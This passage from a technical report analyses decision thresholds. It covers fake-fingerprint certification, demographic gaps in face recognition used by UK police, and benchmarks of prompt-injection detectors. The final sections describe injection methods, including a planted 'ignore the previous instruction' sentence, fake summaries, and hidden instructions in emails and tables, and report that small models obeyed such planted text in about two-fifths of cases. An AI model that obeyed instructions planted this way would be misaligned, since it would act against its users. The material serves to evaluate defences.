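A certificate covers only the species of fake that the laboratory tried. The FIDO Alliance does not test Level C fakes, which take experts more than a week to make and include silicone masks and finely detailed 3D-printed fingers. It also leaves out fingerprint moulds made with the owner's help. The laboratory has to give the company its recipes and materials well before the test, which makes the procedure fair and repeatable but also allows the company to prepare for exactly those fakes. A company that did so could pass without making its product any harder to fool with other recipes.

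Detectors vary in how much worse they do on unfamiliar fakes. Tolosana and colleagues cite a study in which error rates rose sixfold when the testers used species absent from the detector's training data. Their own detector did far better, with an error rate of 1.36% at the threshold where both errors were equal, in a test that included five species absent from its training data. It uses short-wave infrared images, in which skin looks different from most other materials. A detector that recognises skin has an advantage over one that recognises particular fakes, since skin does not change when attackers switch materials. But the five species also came from the researchers' own collection, and nobody had designed them to defeat this detector.

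Android acknowledges the same limit. Its face test covers copies of the owner's face but not other attacks, such as patterns of light designed to confuse the recognition software. No one had shown such an attack to work against systems that measure depth, but Android sees no reason in principle why one could not, and plans to revise the test if one is shown to work.

Revisions to certification requirements follow new attacks after some delay. In 2023, the FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos to its Level A and B tests, after cheap tools could already animate a face from a single photo. Products certified under earlier versions did not have to pass that test.

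## One face-recognition threshold across population groups and police forces

The false accept rate on a FIDO certificate is an average over everyone in the test, so a product can meet the limit and still confuse elderly women with one another far more often than it confuses young men. NIST has measured such differences in face recognition for years, using government photographs of millions of people whose sex, age and country of birth it knows. British police have had to decide what to do about these differences in systems they already use.

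### False matches by birthplace, sex and age

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other collections, the researchers compared people by country of birth, using 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

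NIST gave each algorithm one threshold for everyone. *Fairness in Biometrics* (de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, 2020) explains that NIST sets this threshold using a separate set of comparisons between different people, without regard to demographic group. Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies instead fix the same false match rate in every group and then compare the false non-match rates. That amounts to giving each group its own threshold, which real systems rarely do, and it hides any difference in false matches between groups.

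At a single threshold, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. On the immigration photographs, most algorithms had the highest false match rates for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and the lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data affect these differences, although Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes.

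False non-matches depended more on image quality. In the mugshots, which follow a photographic standard, Black people had the lowest false non-match rates. In the photographs taken hurriedly at the border, people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have higher rates than others. A claim that an algorithm "works worse" for some group therefore means little unless the tester specifies the type of error and the kind of photograph.

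The false match rate also depends on which strangers are compared. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which strangers of the same age, sex and race were falsely matched about 100 times as often as strangers paired at random. In a test group with equal numbers of men and women, about half of all random pairs differ in sex. These pairs are easy to tell apart, so they lower the average false match rate. A threshold that gives a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 on random pairs could give 1 in 100 among people of the same age, sex and race.

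NIST's continuing test avoids the easy pairs. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, it compares only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and sets each algorithm's threshold so that the false match rate over all these pairs is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises the results from March 2025. The top algorithm's false match rate was about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. By NIST's unrounded figures, the second rate was 358 times the first. Averages for the ten best algorithms were less extreme:

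| Groups compared | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans | 23 |
| Women to men | 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20 to 35 | 2.9 |

The largest ratios are the least certain. A narrow group such as West African women over 65 has fewer photographs, which makes its error rate noisier, and dividing one noisy rate by another adds to the noise. Wrong names on visa records can also produce apparent false matches, and these mistakes may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the federation that the ratio between racial groups is about 1.5 in practice, far below NIST's figures, but the company has a commercial interest in a low ratio.

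Better algorithms make fewer errors in every group, but the ratios between groups have not reliably shrunk. The federation compared successive versions of leading algorithms and found that some had become much more even across groups and others less even. NIST's one-to-one results of September 2026 changed the order of the leading companies but still showed demographic disparities (Singal, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, 2026).

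In a database search, the make-up of the database also affects the gap in false positives between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes searches of photographs of about 350,000 people. In one example, East Asian women had about 200 times as many false positives as Eastern European women, but the database also contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women. If false positives rise in proportion to the number of similar people in the database, the database accounts for a factor of 3.4 and the algorithm for the remaining factor of about 60. A police force whose database had a different make-up would get a different ratio from the same algorithm and threshold.

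### Differences in scores and differences in errors

Grother and colleagues distinguish differential performance, where scores have different distributions in two groups, from differential outcome, where the groups have different error rates once the operator applies a threshold. Differential performance has consequences only if it leads to differential outcome. If images of different people score 0.3 on average in one group and 0.4 in another, but none of these scores reaches the threshold of 0.9, neither group has any false matches.

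AUROC can fail to show a differential outcome at all. Suppose two groups have scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, comparisons between strangers average 0 and comparisons of a person with their own record average 6. In group B, both averages are one point higher, at 1 and 7. The averages are 6 apart in both groups, so both groups have the same AUROC, which is above 0.9999.

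Suppose a developer tests only on group A and chooses a threshold of 3.72, which gives a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. In group B, the same threshold gives a rate of about 1 in 300. The system also wrongly rejects group B's members less often on their own devices, in 0.05% of comparisons, against 1.1% for group A. The two groups have identical ROC curves, but the threshold falls at a different point on each. For this reason, De Freitas Pereira and Marcel object to studies that compare groups by the area under the curve. The objection applies to any score with one threshold for everyone, including a content classifier's score.

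### Summary measures of fairness

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel call a system fair at a threshold if every group has nearly the same false match rate and nearly the same false non-match rate there. Their Fairness Discrepancy Rate measures how far a system departs from this. For a threshold τ, let

A(τ) = the largest difference in false match rate between any two groups,

B(τ) = the largest difference in false non-match rate between any two groups.

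Then

Fairness Discrepancy Rate(τ) = 1 − (αA(τ) + (1 − α)B(τ)),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the tester gives to false matches. A value of 1 means that the groups have equal error rates. Despite its name, the measure therefore goes up as discrepancies go down.

One of their examples is an artificial system with three groups and a threshold meant to give a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. The false match rates are 0.2%, 0% and 0%, and the false non-match rates are 1.6%, 9.2% and 30.4%. The largest difference between groups is 0.002 in false match rate (A) and 0.288 in false non-match rate (B). With equal weights, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate is 1 − (0.001 + 0.144), or 0.855. A second artificial system, with nearly equal error rates in all three groups, scores 0.999.

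The Fairness Discrepancy Rate uses differences between error rates, so it is insensitive to the gaps that NIST found. Suppose one group has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and another has 1 in 100, with equal false non-match rates. The difference, A, is 0.0099, and the Fairness Discrepancy Rate is 0.995. By this measure the system is almost perfectly fair, although strangers in the second group match 100 times as often as in the first. Raising α to put all the weight on false matches would lower the result only to 0.990.

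Ratios show the gap better. ISO/IEC 19795-10, the part of the biometric testing standard on differences between demographic groups, was published in 2024 and requires two summary measures, according to NIST. The first is the highest group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the geometric mean is 1 in 1,000, so the ratio is 10. A ratio of 1 would mean the rates are equal. The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower values mean more equal error rates. In small tests, a group may have no errors, which makes the geometric mean zero and the ratio undefined.

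A summary measure also hides which group is worse off and which type of error accounts for the difference. Grother and colleagues want testers to report both error rates for every group at the threshold in use, and to state the target false positive rate and whether the threshold is fixed. They also want reports to describe the system's purpose, the consequences of each error and any way to correct it. In 2019 they observed that nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference between groups for any biometric application.

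### Three ways to set the threshold

With groups A and B from the example above, in equal numbers, an operator who wants a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 has three options:

| | Threshold | False matches per 10,000, A | False matches per 10,000, B | False non-match rate, A | False non-match rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, set on both groups together | 4.55 | 0.03 | 1.9 | 7.4% | 0.7% |
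| One threshold, set on group B | 4.72 | 0.01 | 1 | 10.0% | 1.1% |
| A threshold for each group | 3.72 and 4.72 | 1 | 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The first option is the usual one. It needs no information about the person in front of the camera, and NIST points out that a system usually cannot adjust to that person. The overall rate meets the target, but group B has about 70 times as many false matches as group A. If group B were a small minority, its false matches would barely affect the overall rate.

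Setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches keeps false matches low for every group. NIST's login guidelines in effect require this, because every group has to meet their limit on false matches. But the system now wrongly rejects one in ten comparisons from group A. A phone user can try again or enter a PIN, while a police search will miss people who are in the database. The operator also has to know which group has the most false matches, which depends on how finely the tester divides the population. A threshold set for women may be too low for women over 65, and error rates are less certain for smaller groups.

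Separate thresholds look best in the table only because the two groups in the example differ by a simple shift. If scores overlapped more in group B, no pair of thresholds could equalise both errors. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel also object that treating people differently by race or sex may be unethical in itself, and that the system would first have to work out each person's group. That takes another classifier, which will make its own mistakes, possibly more for some groups. People of mixed ancestry may fit no category. If a system instead asks people to state their group, an impostor can name the one with the lowest threshold. Grother and colleagues also considered and rejected thresholds tailored to individual users.

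Changing the algorithm may do more than any of these. Grother and colleagues found a few database search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups, including one from the Japanese company NEC. An operator who can't replace the algorithm still has to choose a threshold.

### Live recognition in London and Cardiff

London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use NEC software to compare passers-by with a watchlist. According to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), a police web page, the two forces already knew from NIST's tests that the algorithm performed well, but they wanted to know how it performed in their own operations. They therefore commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory.

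*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the laboratory's method. In the summer of 2022, volunteers and hired extras joined the crowds at five police deployments and walked past the cameras about 4,000 times in all. The laboratory later replayed the video against its own watchlists. To measure false positives, it used 178,000 police photographs of other people, with equal numbers in each ethnic group and sex. A watchlist this large produces enough errors to study, and the laboratory then scaled the false-positive rates down to match the size of a real watchlist.

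| Threshold | Share of listed people recognised | False positives per pass | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the excess of false positives among Black people was statistically significant. At 0.60, Mansfield found no significant imbalance and judged the system equitable. With adjusted settings for detecting faces in the video, the software recognised 89% of people on the watchlist at that threshold, and the expected false positive rate with a watchlist of 10,000 was about 1 in 6,000. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above "where operationally possible".

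The finding of no significant imbalance at 0.60 is based on only six people with a false match. None of them was White, although White people accounted for 45% of the passes. If every pass had carried the same risk and the six cases were independent, the chance that none would be White is 0.55⁶, or about 3%. This comparison was chosen after the results were known, so the 3% figure overstates the evidence. But the pattern at 0.60 resembles the one at 0.56, and six people are too few to show that the difference had disappeared. It is safer to conclude that, with a short watchlist, false positives at 0.60 are rare enough that few people in any group would experience one.

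Recognition rates for people on the watchlist varied less between groups. At 0.60 with the adjusted settings, the software recognised 91% of Asian, 89% of White and 86% of Black people, and the differences were not statistically significant. Black women had the lowest rate, 83%, but the difference was just short of significant. People under 21 had a significantly lower rate, but most of them had attended on the most crowded day, when taller people may have blocked the camera's view of shorter ones.

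The threshold of 0.60 was NEC's default. The laboratory tested a range around it and found it acceptable, but neither the laboratory nor the police had derived the threshold from a tolerable error rate. A default can also be badly wrong for police work. The Federation of American Scientists describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, ran Amazon's software at its default of 80% and found that it matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. The ACLU answered that a system with an inaccurate default and little guidance was itself dangerous.

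When the results came out in 2023, the two forces reaffirmed their commitment to the technology. Computer Weekly reported that the central finding was equitable outcomes across gender and ethnicity at a threshold of 0.6. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*, Mansfield told a parliamentary committee in May that the system began to show bias against Black people at "low and easy thresholds", but that he believed the police did not use them. The public assurance of equitable outcomes therefore depended on a setting that the forces could change.

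### Searching the Police National Database

Police across Britain also search custody photographs for people seen in CCTV footage, phone videos or social media posts. The Police National Database has about 19 million such photographs, and officers run about 25,000 face searches a month. The software, from the German company Cognitec, lists the most similar faces that score above the threshold, and a trained operator and an investigator then check them by eye.

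The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, tests this software on photographs of the same 401 volunteers and extras. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 searches for people who were not. A false positive is a search for someone not in the database that returns anyone above the threshold.

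| Threshold | False positives: White | Asian | Black | Black women | Correct matches found: White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 99.1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% |

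At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for White people. The exact ratio is very uncertain because the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, but the difference is far too big to be chance. Among Black people, the rate also differed by gender, at 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but the software then found significantly fewer of the correct matches for Black people than for White or Asian people. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise. Compared with 0.80, it cut false positives for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, while the overall share of correct matches fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. These figures come from fairly good photographs, though, and the laboratory warns that the right threshold may change with image quality. Correct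 matches from blurred CCTV images probably score lower, so a stricter threshold would lose more of them.

The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test. If each extra photograph added an independent chance of error, as in the watchlist formula, an overall false positive rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 would rise above 90%. The formula may not fit this software, and blurred images may produce fewer high scores of any kind. Still, the false positive rates in the table are not estimates for the real database, and the real rates are likely to be higher for photographs similar to those in the test.

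A false positive in these searches mainly affects the person whose custody photograph is wrongly matched, because they become a possible suspect. To see who would be affected, the laboratory examined the top face returned in searches for people who were not in the database. It gave equal weight to searches for men and women of the three ethnic groups, so an unbiased system would return about 17% from each of the six groups. Without a threshold, the shares ranged from 13% for White men to 20% for Black women. With a threshold of 0.70, they ranged from 4% to 37%. The threshold made the shares less equal, but two-thirds of these searches then returned nobody.

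The results also depend on whom police search for. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, White men made up 29% of the top faces at 0.70 and Black women 9%, because police arrest many more White men. A Black woman in the database could still face a higher risk than that 9% suggests, because the false matches for her group are spread over fewer people.

### A higher threshold for one month

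Police chiefs learned in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, that the laboratory had found more incorrect matches in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, at which the differences were much smaller. Wilding and Boffey use the council's documents to describe these events in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

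The order lasted about a month. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 such searches to 3,500. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the police reversed the decision. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change had greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but also recorded "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

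The fall from 56% to 14% includes both correct and incorrect matches, so it does not show how much useful information the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only 7 percentage points. The much larger fall in real searches could mean that most of the missing leads were wrong, or that correct matches from poor images score low. To distinguish these explanations, the police would have needed to follow up a sample of the lost matches and count how many had led to the right person. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

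The police and the Home Office responded to the concern about bias by pointing to human review. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that officers treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and must look for corroboration before they act. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a wrong match. Human review is an uncertain safeguard, however. The Federation of American Scientists points out that face recognition software is often more accurate than people, and that its mistakes tend to be hard cases that reviewers may also get wrong. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers' accuracy varies with their own race and sex and those of the people in the photographs.

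### What the public learned

The Home Office published the laboratory's results on 4 December 2025. In its summary, it reported that at the setting police used, the software returned the correct match in over 99% of searches where the database contained one. It added that the software was more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances". The summary gave no figure for false positives and did not state the threshold, which the Home Office and the police chiefs' council also refused to disclose to Wilding and Boffey.

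In the laboratory's test, the overall share of correct matches was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so a setting that found over 99% was probably around 0.80 or lower. At such thresholds, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match at least 9.9% of the time, which is hard to describe as a limited set of circumstances.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy head said the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, and called this disappointing given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, called the bias "concerning" and "in-built".

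Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* found that the police database also ran old software, version 5.5 from 2020, although Cognitec had reached version 5.9. The Home Office had by then bought a different algorithm, which it planned to test in operation early in 2026, and had asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used face searches. It said police could use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Like the 2023 assurance about live recognition, that description holds only at certain thresholds, and the Home Office did not say which threshold police would use or how many matches they would get at that threshold.

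## Prompt-injection detectors at a fixed false positive rate

Many developers of prompt-injection detectors have reported high accuracy without the corresponding false positive rate, much as the Home Office left out the threshold for police face searches. Fixing the false positive rate first, usually at 1%, makes detectors easier to compare. But tests from 2026 show that a detector with an excellent result at 1% can still flag a third of the harmless prompts of some kinds, or miss most attacks of another kind.

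### What the detector receives

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates prompt injection with an application that summarises documents. The developer's prompt asks for a summary, and the application adds the document after it. Suppose the document is the American Declaration of Independence, with a sentence added at the end telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and print "Injected". The model may print that word instead of a summary. The simplest attacks only add a new instruction. Others also tell the model to ignore what came before, or insert a fake summary so that the original task appears finished.

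A detector may receive a bare prompt, such as a chat message telling the model to drop its rules, or a whole document with one planted sentence. The difference matters because the same words can be harmless or an attack depending on where they appear. "Translate your answer into French" is an ordinary request from a user, but an attack if a stranger puts it in an email that the user's assistant is summarising. *PIShield* (2025), which describes a detector that uses a language model's internal activity, treats any instruction in untrusted data as a sign of attack. It acknowledges that harmless documents can also contain instructions, and that the line between these and attacks is often ambiguous. An installation manual, for example, consists mostly of instructions.

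What counts as normal traffic also depends on who operates the detector. An application developer's detector receives only that application's inputs, while a model provider's also receives ordinary chat. Jacob and colleagues consider this chat almost free of injections, since users have little reason to attack themselves. The volume of chat is so high that even a low false positive rate would block many people.

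### One rate, different tests

In January 2025, Jacob and colleagues made detection at strict false positive rates their main measure. Their detector caught 94.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% but only 47.5% at 0.05%. They set these thresholds on the test data and acknowledge that they should have used separate data. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the model card for Meta's free detector, lists detection rates of 97.5% for the larger of its two versions and 88.7% for the smaller, both at a false positive rate of 1%.

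The original Prompt Guard has three published detection rates at a false positive rate of about 1%. Meta first reported 71%, according to Jacob and colleagues, who measured 12.8% on their own benchmark. The newer model card gives 21.2%. The tests used different attacks and different harmless prompts, and Jacob and colleagues counted a flag only if the model labelled it an injection. A false positive rate of 1% therefore means little without a description of the harmless prompts used to measure it, just as a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 depends on which strangers the tester compares.

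### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures false positives on difficult prompts as well as detection. Its main part contains 35,000 attacks and harmless prompts, divided into training, validation and test splits, with all paraphrases of a prompt in the same split. Five further sets each test for one weakness, such as vulnerability to attacks disguised with odd characters.

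They tested seven detectors. They trained three themselves: two neural networks, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and a simpler model that weighs words and pairs of words. Two others were ready-made injection detectors, ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI. The last two were Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, and the larger Prompt Guard 2, which Shire and Kim also class as a broad safety model. For the detectors they trained, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on the validation data. F1 combines precision and the detection rate:

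F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. On the ordinary test data, DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.988 at a threshold of 0.5 and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts.

The results were much worse on 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and the behaviour of AI models. Shire and Kim took 872 from public collections, selecting them by topic, regardless of whether any detector flagged them. They wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. Two people independently labelled a sample of 200 and disagreed on only one, so wrong labels cannot explain much of the result.

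| Detector, at its default threshold | Public prompts flagged | Written prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word-weighting model | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 flagged relatively few of these prompts, but they caught only 37% and 42% of the attacks in the ordinary test. ProtectAI did better on the public prompts than any detector Shire and Kim trained, and still caught 86% of attacks.

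The word-weighting model gives some idea of the cause. Words such as "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" raise its score, and people who work on AI security often use them. The model gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help with a system prompt designed to resist hijacking. The neural networks may rely on similar shortcuts, but Shire and Kim did not examine their internal workings.

### A threshold chosen with the answers in view

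Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 to see whether a stricter one would solve the problem. At no threshold did any of their three detectors have both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false positive rates averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the word-weighting model.

They then made the task easier by using the difficult prompts and their labels to choose the threshold, which no operator could do in practice. They also accepted any threshold at which the detector caught at least half of the attacks. DeBERTa still flagged at least 15.5% of all the difficult prompts, which conflicts with a suggestion in the same passage that it could just reach 10%. DistilBERT could reach 10% and even 5%, but then caught only 79% of attacks.

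This happens because some of the difficult prompts score about as high as real attacks. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 63% of the difficult prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32% a score of 0.9 or more. A threshold high enough to let the high-scoring prompts through also lets through the attacks that score below them. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

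Extra training helped only with prompts similar to those added. Shire and Kim retrained the two neural networks with 419 more harmless prompts of the kind they had written for the test. DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. A fingerprint company could get a similarly misleading result by preparing for a laboratory's known recipes for fake fingerprints. Training on harmless prompts from public sources might work better, but Shire and Kim did not try it.

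### Rankings and precision at low false positive rates

Shire and Kim also report that the ranking of their two neural networks reverses at low false positive rates. DeBERTa has a slightly higher AUROC than DistilBERT over the whole ROC curve (0.998 against 0.997), but scores lower over the part of the curve with false positive rates below 10% (0.850 against 0.937).

This reversal is weak evidence for preferring DistilBERT. At a false positive rate of exactly 1%, DeBERTa still catches more attacks, 98.4% against 96.3%. Also, if DeBERTa catches at least 98.4% of attacks at every false positive rate from 1% to 10%, its average detection rate between 0% and 10% must be at least 88.6%. The figure of 0.850 is lower than that, so it probably comes from different data.

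Jacob and colleagues' results contain a clearer example. By AUROC, the original Prompt Guard beats InjecGuard, another free detector, by 0.874 to 0.765. Their detection rates at fixed false positive rates change places more than once:

| False positive rate | Prompt Guard | InjecGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.8% | 20.4% |
| 0.5% | 12.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 4.3% |

The bottom row is the least reliable. The test had about 24,000 prompts, so a false positive rate of 0.05% corresponds to at most 12 false positives, fewer than the 30 errors that biometric testers look for. But even using only the top rows, a buyer would choose a different product than they would using AUROC.

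The best detector can also change with the test set. Akinrele and Gowda found that neural networks did best on prompts like those in their training data and on a general jailbreak test. When the harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks, a simple word-weighting model was unexpectedly competitive.

Shire and Kim also calculated the precision of their two neural networks at different base rates, using the thresholds they had chosen on the validation data:

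| Harmless prompts to attacks | DeBERTa precision | DistilBERT precision |
|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99:1 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 999:1 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

With 999 harmless prompts for every attack, a reviewer of DeBERTa's flags would open about 14 prompts for each real attack found. This assumes ordinary harmless traffic, of which DeBERTa flags about 1.3%. If 5% of the harmless traffic resembled the public security prompts, the overall false positive rate would more than double, and precision would fall to about 3%. A helpdesk for software developers could easily receive that much security-related traffic.

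### One threshold for sixteen benchmarks

Some developers choose a new threshold for each benchmark, which makes a detector look better than it would in use, where one threshold must work for all inputs. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) apply a single threshold to 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks to test their own detector, Gate, which they describe only as a black box. They divide the prompts into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, and repeat this for each part, so that every prompt is scored by a model that has not trained on it.

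They choose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a false positive rate of at most 1%. The cap makes a large difference:

| | F1 | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1, no cap | 98.7% | 98.9% | 4.2% |
| Best F1, cap of 1% | 97.4% | 95.4% | 1.0% |

Without the cap, F1 favours a lenient threshold because about 73% of the benchmark prompts are attacks. With so few harmless prompts, false alarms hardly reduce precision. If one in every 1,000 prompts were an attack, the capped threshold would have a precision of about 9% and an F1 of 0.16, with the same detector and error rates. Since the cap determines the result here, Goehausen and Sousa could have fixed the false positive rate at 1% and left F1 out of the rule.

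The paper says in one passage that the threshold was chosen on the same predictions used for the results, and in another that it was chosen on separate validation data. The difference is probably small, because a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to about 33 false positives, which is enough for a reasonable estimate.

Goehausen and Sousa also propose a measure of threshold transfer. For each benchmark s, they find the threshold θₛ that would give a false positive rate of 1% on that benchmark alone. With θ as the shared threshold, they define

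spread = standard deviation of (θₛ − θ) over all benchmarks.

A small spread between the thresholds for individual benchmarks is meant to show that one threshold suits them all. The paper plots these thresholds but does not state the spread as a number.

The measure has two problems. Subtracting the same θ from every θₛ does not change the standard deviation, so the measure shows how much the benchmarks' thresholds differ from one another, not how far they are from the shared threshold. The distance between two thresholds is also a poor guide to the difference in their error rates. When Jacob and colleagues raised the original Prompt Guard's threshold from 0.5 to 0.999, its false positive rate fell from 2.9% to 1.8%. Raising the threshold by less than 0.001 more, to 0.99988, lowered the rate to 1.0%.

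At the shared threshold, Gate flags 2.7% of NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with words typical of attacks, and 1.4% of another harmless set. The 1% cap on false positives therefore holds for the pooled prompts but not for every benchmark. In biometric testing, an average false match rate can similarly hide a higher rate for one group of people.

The best threshold may also change when a detector is retrained. In the five training runs of Gate, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, and in Shire and Kim's five runs of DeBERTa it ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Performance on ordinary test data barely changed, because few of those prompts score in the middle of the range. New kinds of prompts might score there, and then thresholds of 0.01 and 0.904 would give very different results.

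### Thresholds frozen before the attacks change

Gate's training data included prompts from the same benchmarks as its test data. A deployed detector must also handle attacks that its operator did not have when setting the threshold. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested this with ProtectAI and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on 399 harmless bare prompts, then kept it fixed.

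The study covers five sets of prompts. The first is the original set, which also contains 263 direct attacks. The second and third hide an instruction at the end of an email or a table. In the second set, the instruction inserts a scam or misinformation, and in the third, it changes the model's task, for example by making it answer in code or another language. The fourth set contains jailbreaks, and the fifth contains only harmless prompts with words typical of attacks. In the column headings, PG2 means Prompt Guard 2.

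| Test set | Missed: ProtectAI | PG2, larger | PG2, smaller | Harmless flagged: ProtectAI | PG2, larger | PG2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks (original set) | 55% | 53% | 84% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Scam or misinformation in a document | 65% | 22% | 90% | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Changed task in a document | 69% | 69% | 97% | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
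| Harmless prompts with attack words | – | – | – | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

With the threshold held fixed, miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, and the false positive rate did not stay at 1%. ProtectAI flagged 40% of the harmless documents but only 31% of the attacks, which were documents with a changed task.

Some of these figures are imprecise. Only about four of the 399 harmless prompts scored above each threshold, so the true false positive rate on similar prompts could be from about 0.4% to 2.6%. The scam and misinformation set has 60 attacks, so the larger Prompt Guard's miss rate on it could be between 12% and 33%. These uncertainties are much smaller than the differences between jailbreaks and changed tasks.

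The high miss rates do not contradict Meta's figures, which come from a test of direct jailbreaks. Meta also designed Prompt Guard 2 to flag only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. It dropped a label for hidden instructions because it found the aim too broad to be useful. A planted sentence that asks for an answer in emojis, without telling the model to ignore anything, falls outside this definition. The detector may be working as designed, but an operator who relies on it to protect an email assistant would still be exposed to such instructions.

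To check whether the missed attacks would have worked, Biswas asked two small open language models to summarise the documents. The models followed the planted instructions in 41% and 43% of cases. Attacks that a detector missed worked about as often as those it caught. Of the attacks that worked, ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard missed between 53% and 68%, and the smaller Prompt Guard missed almost all.

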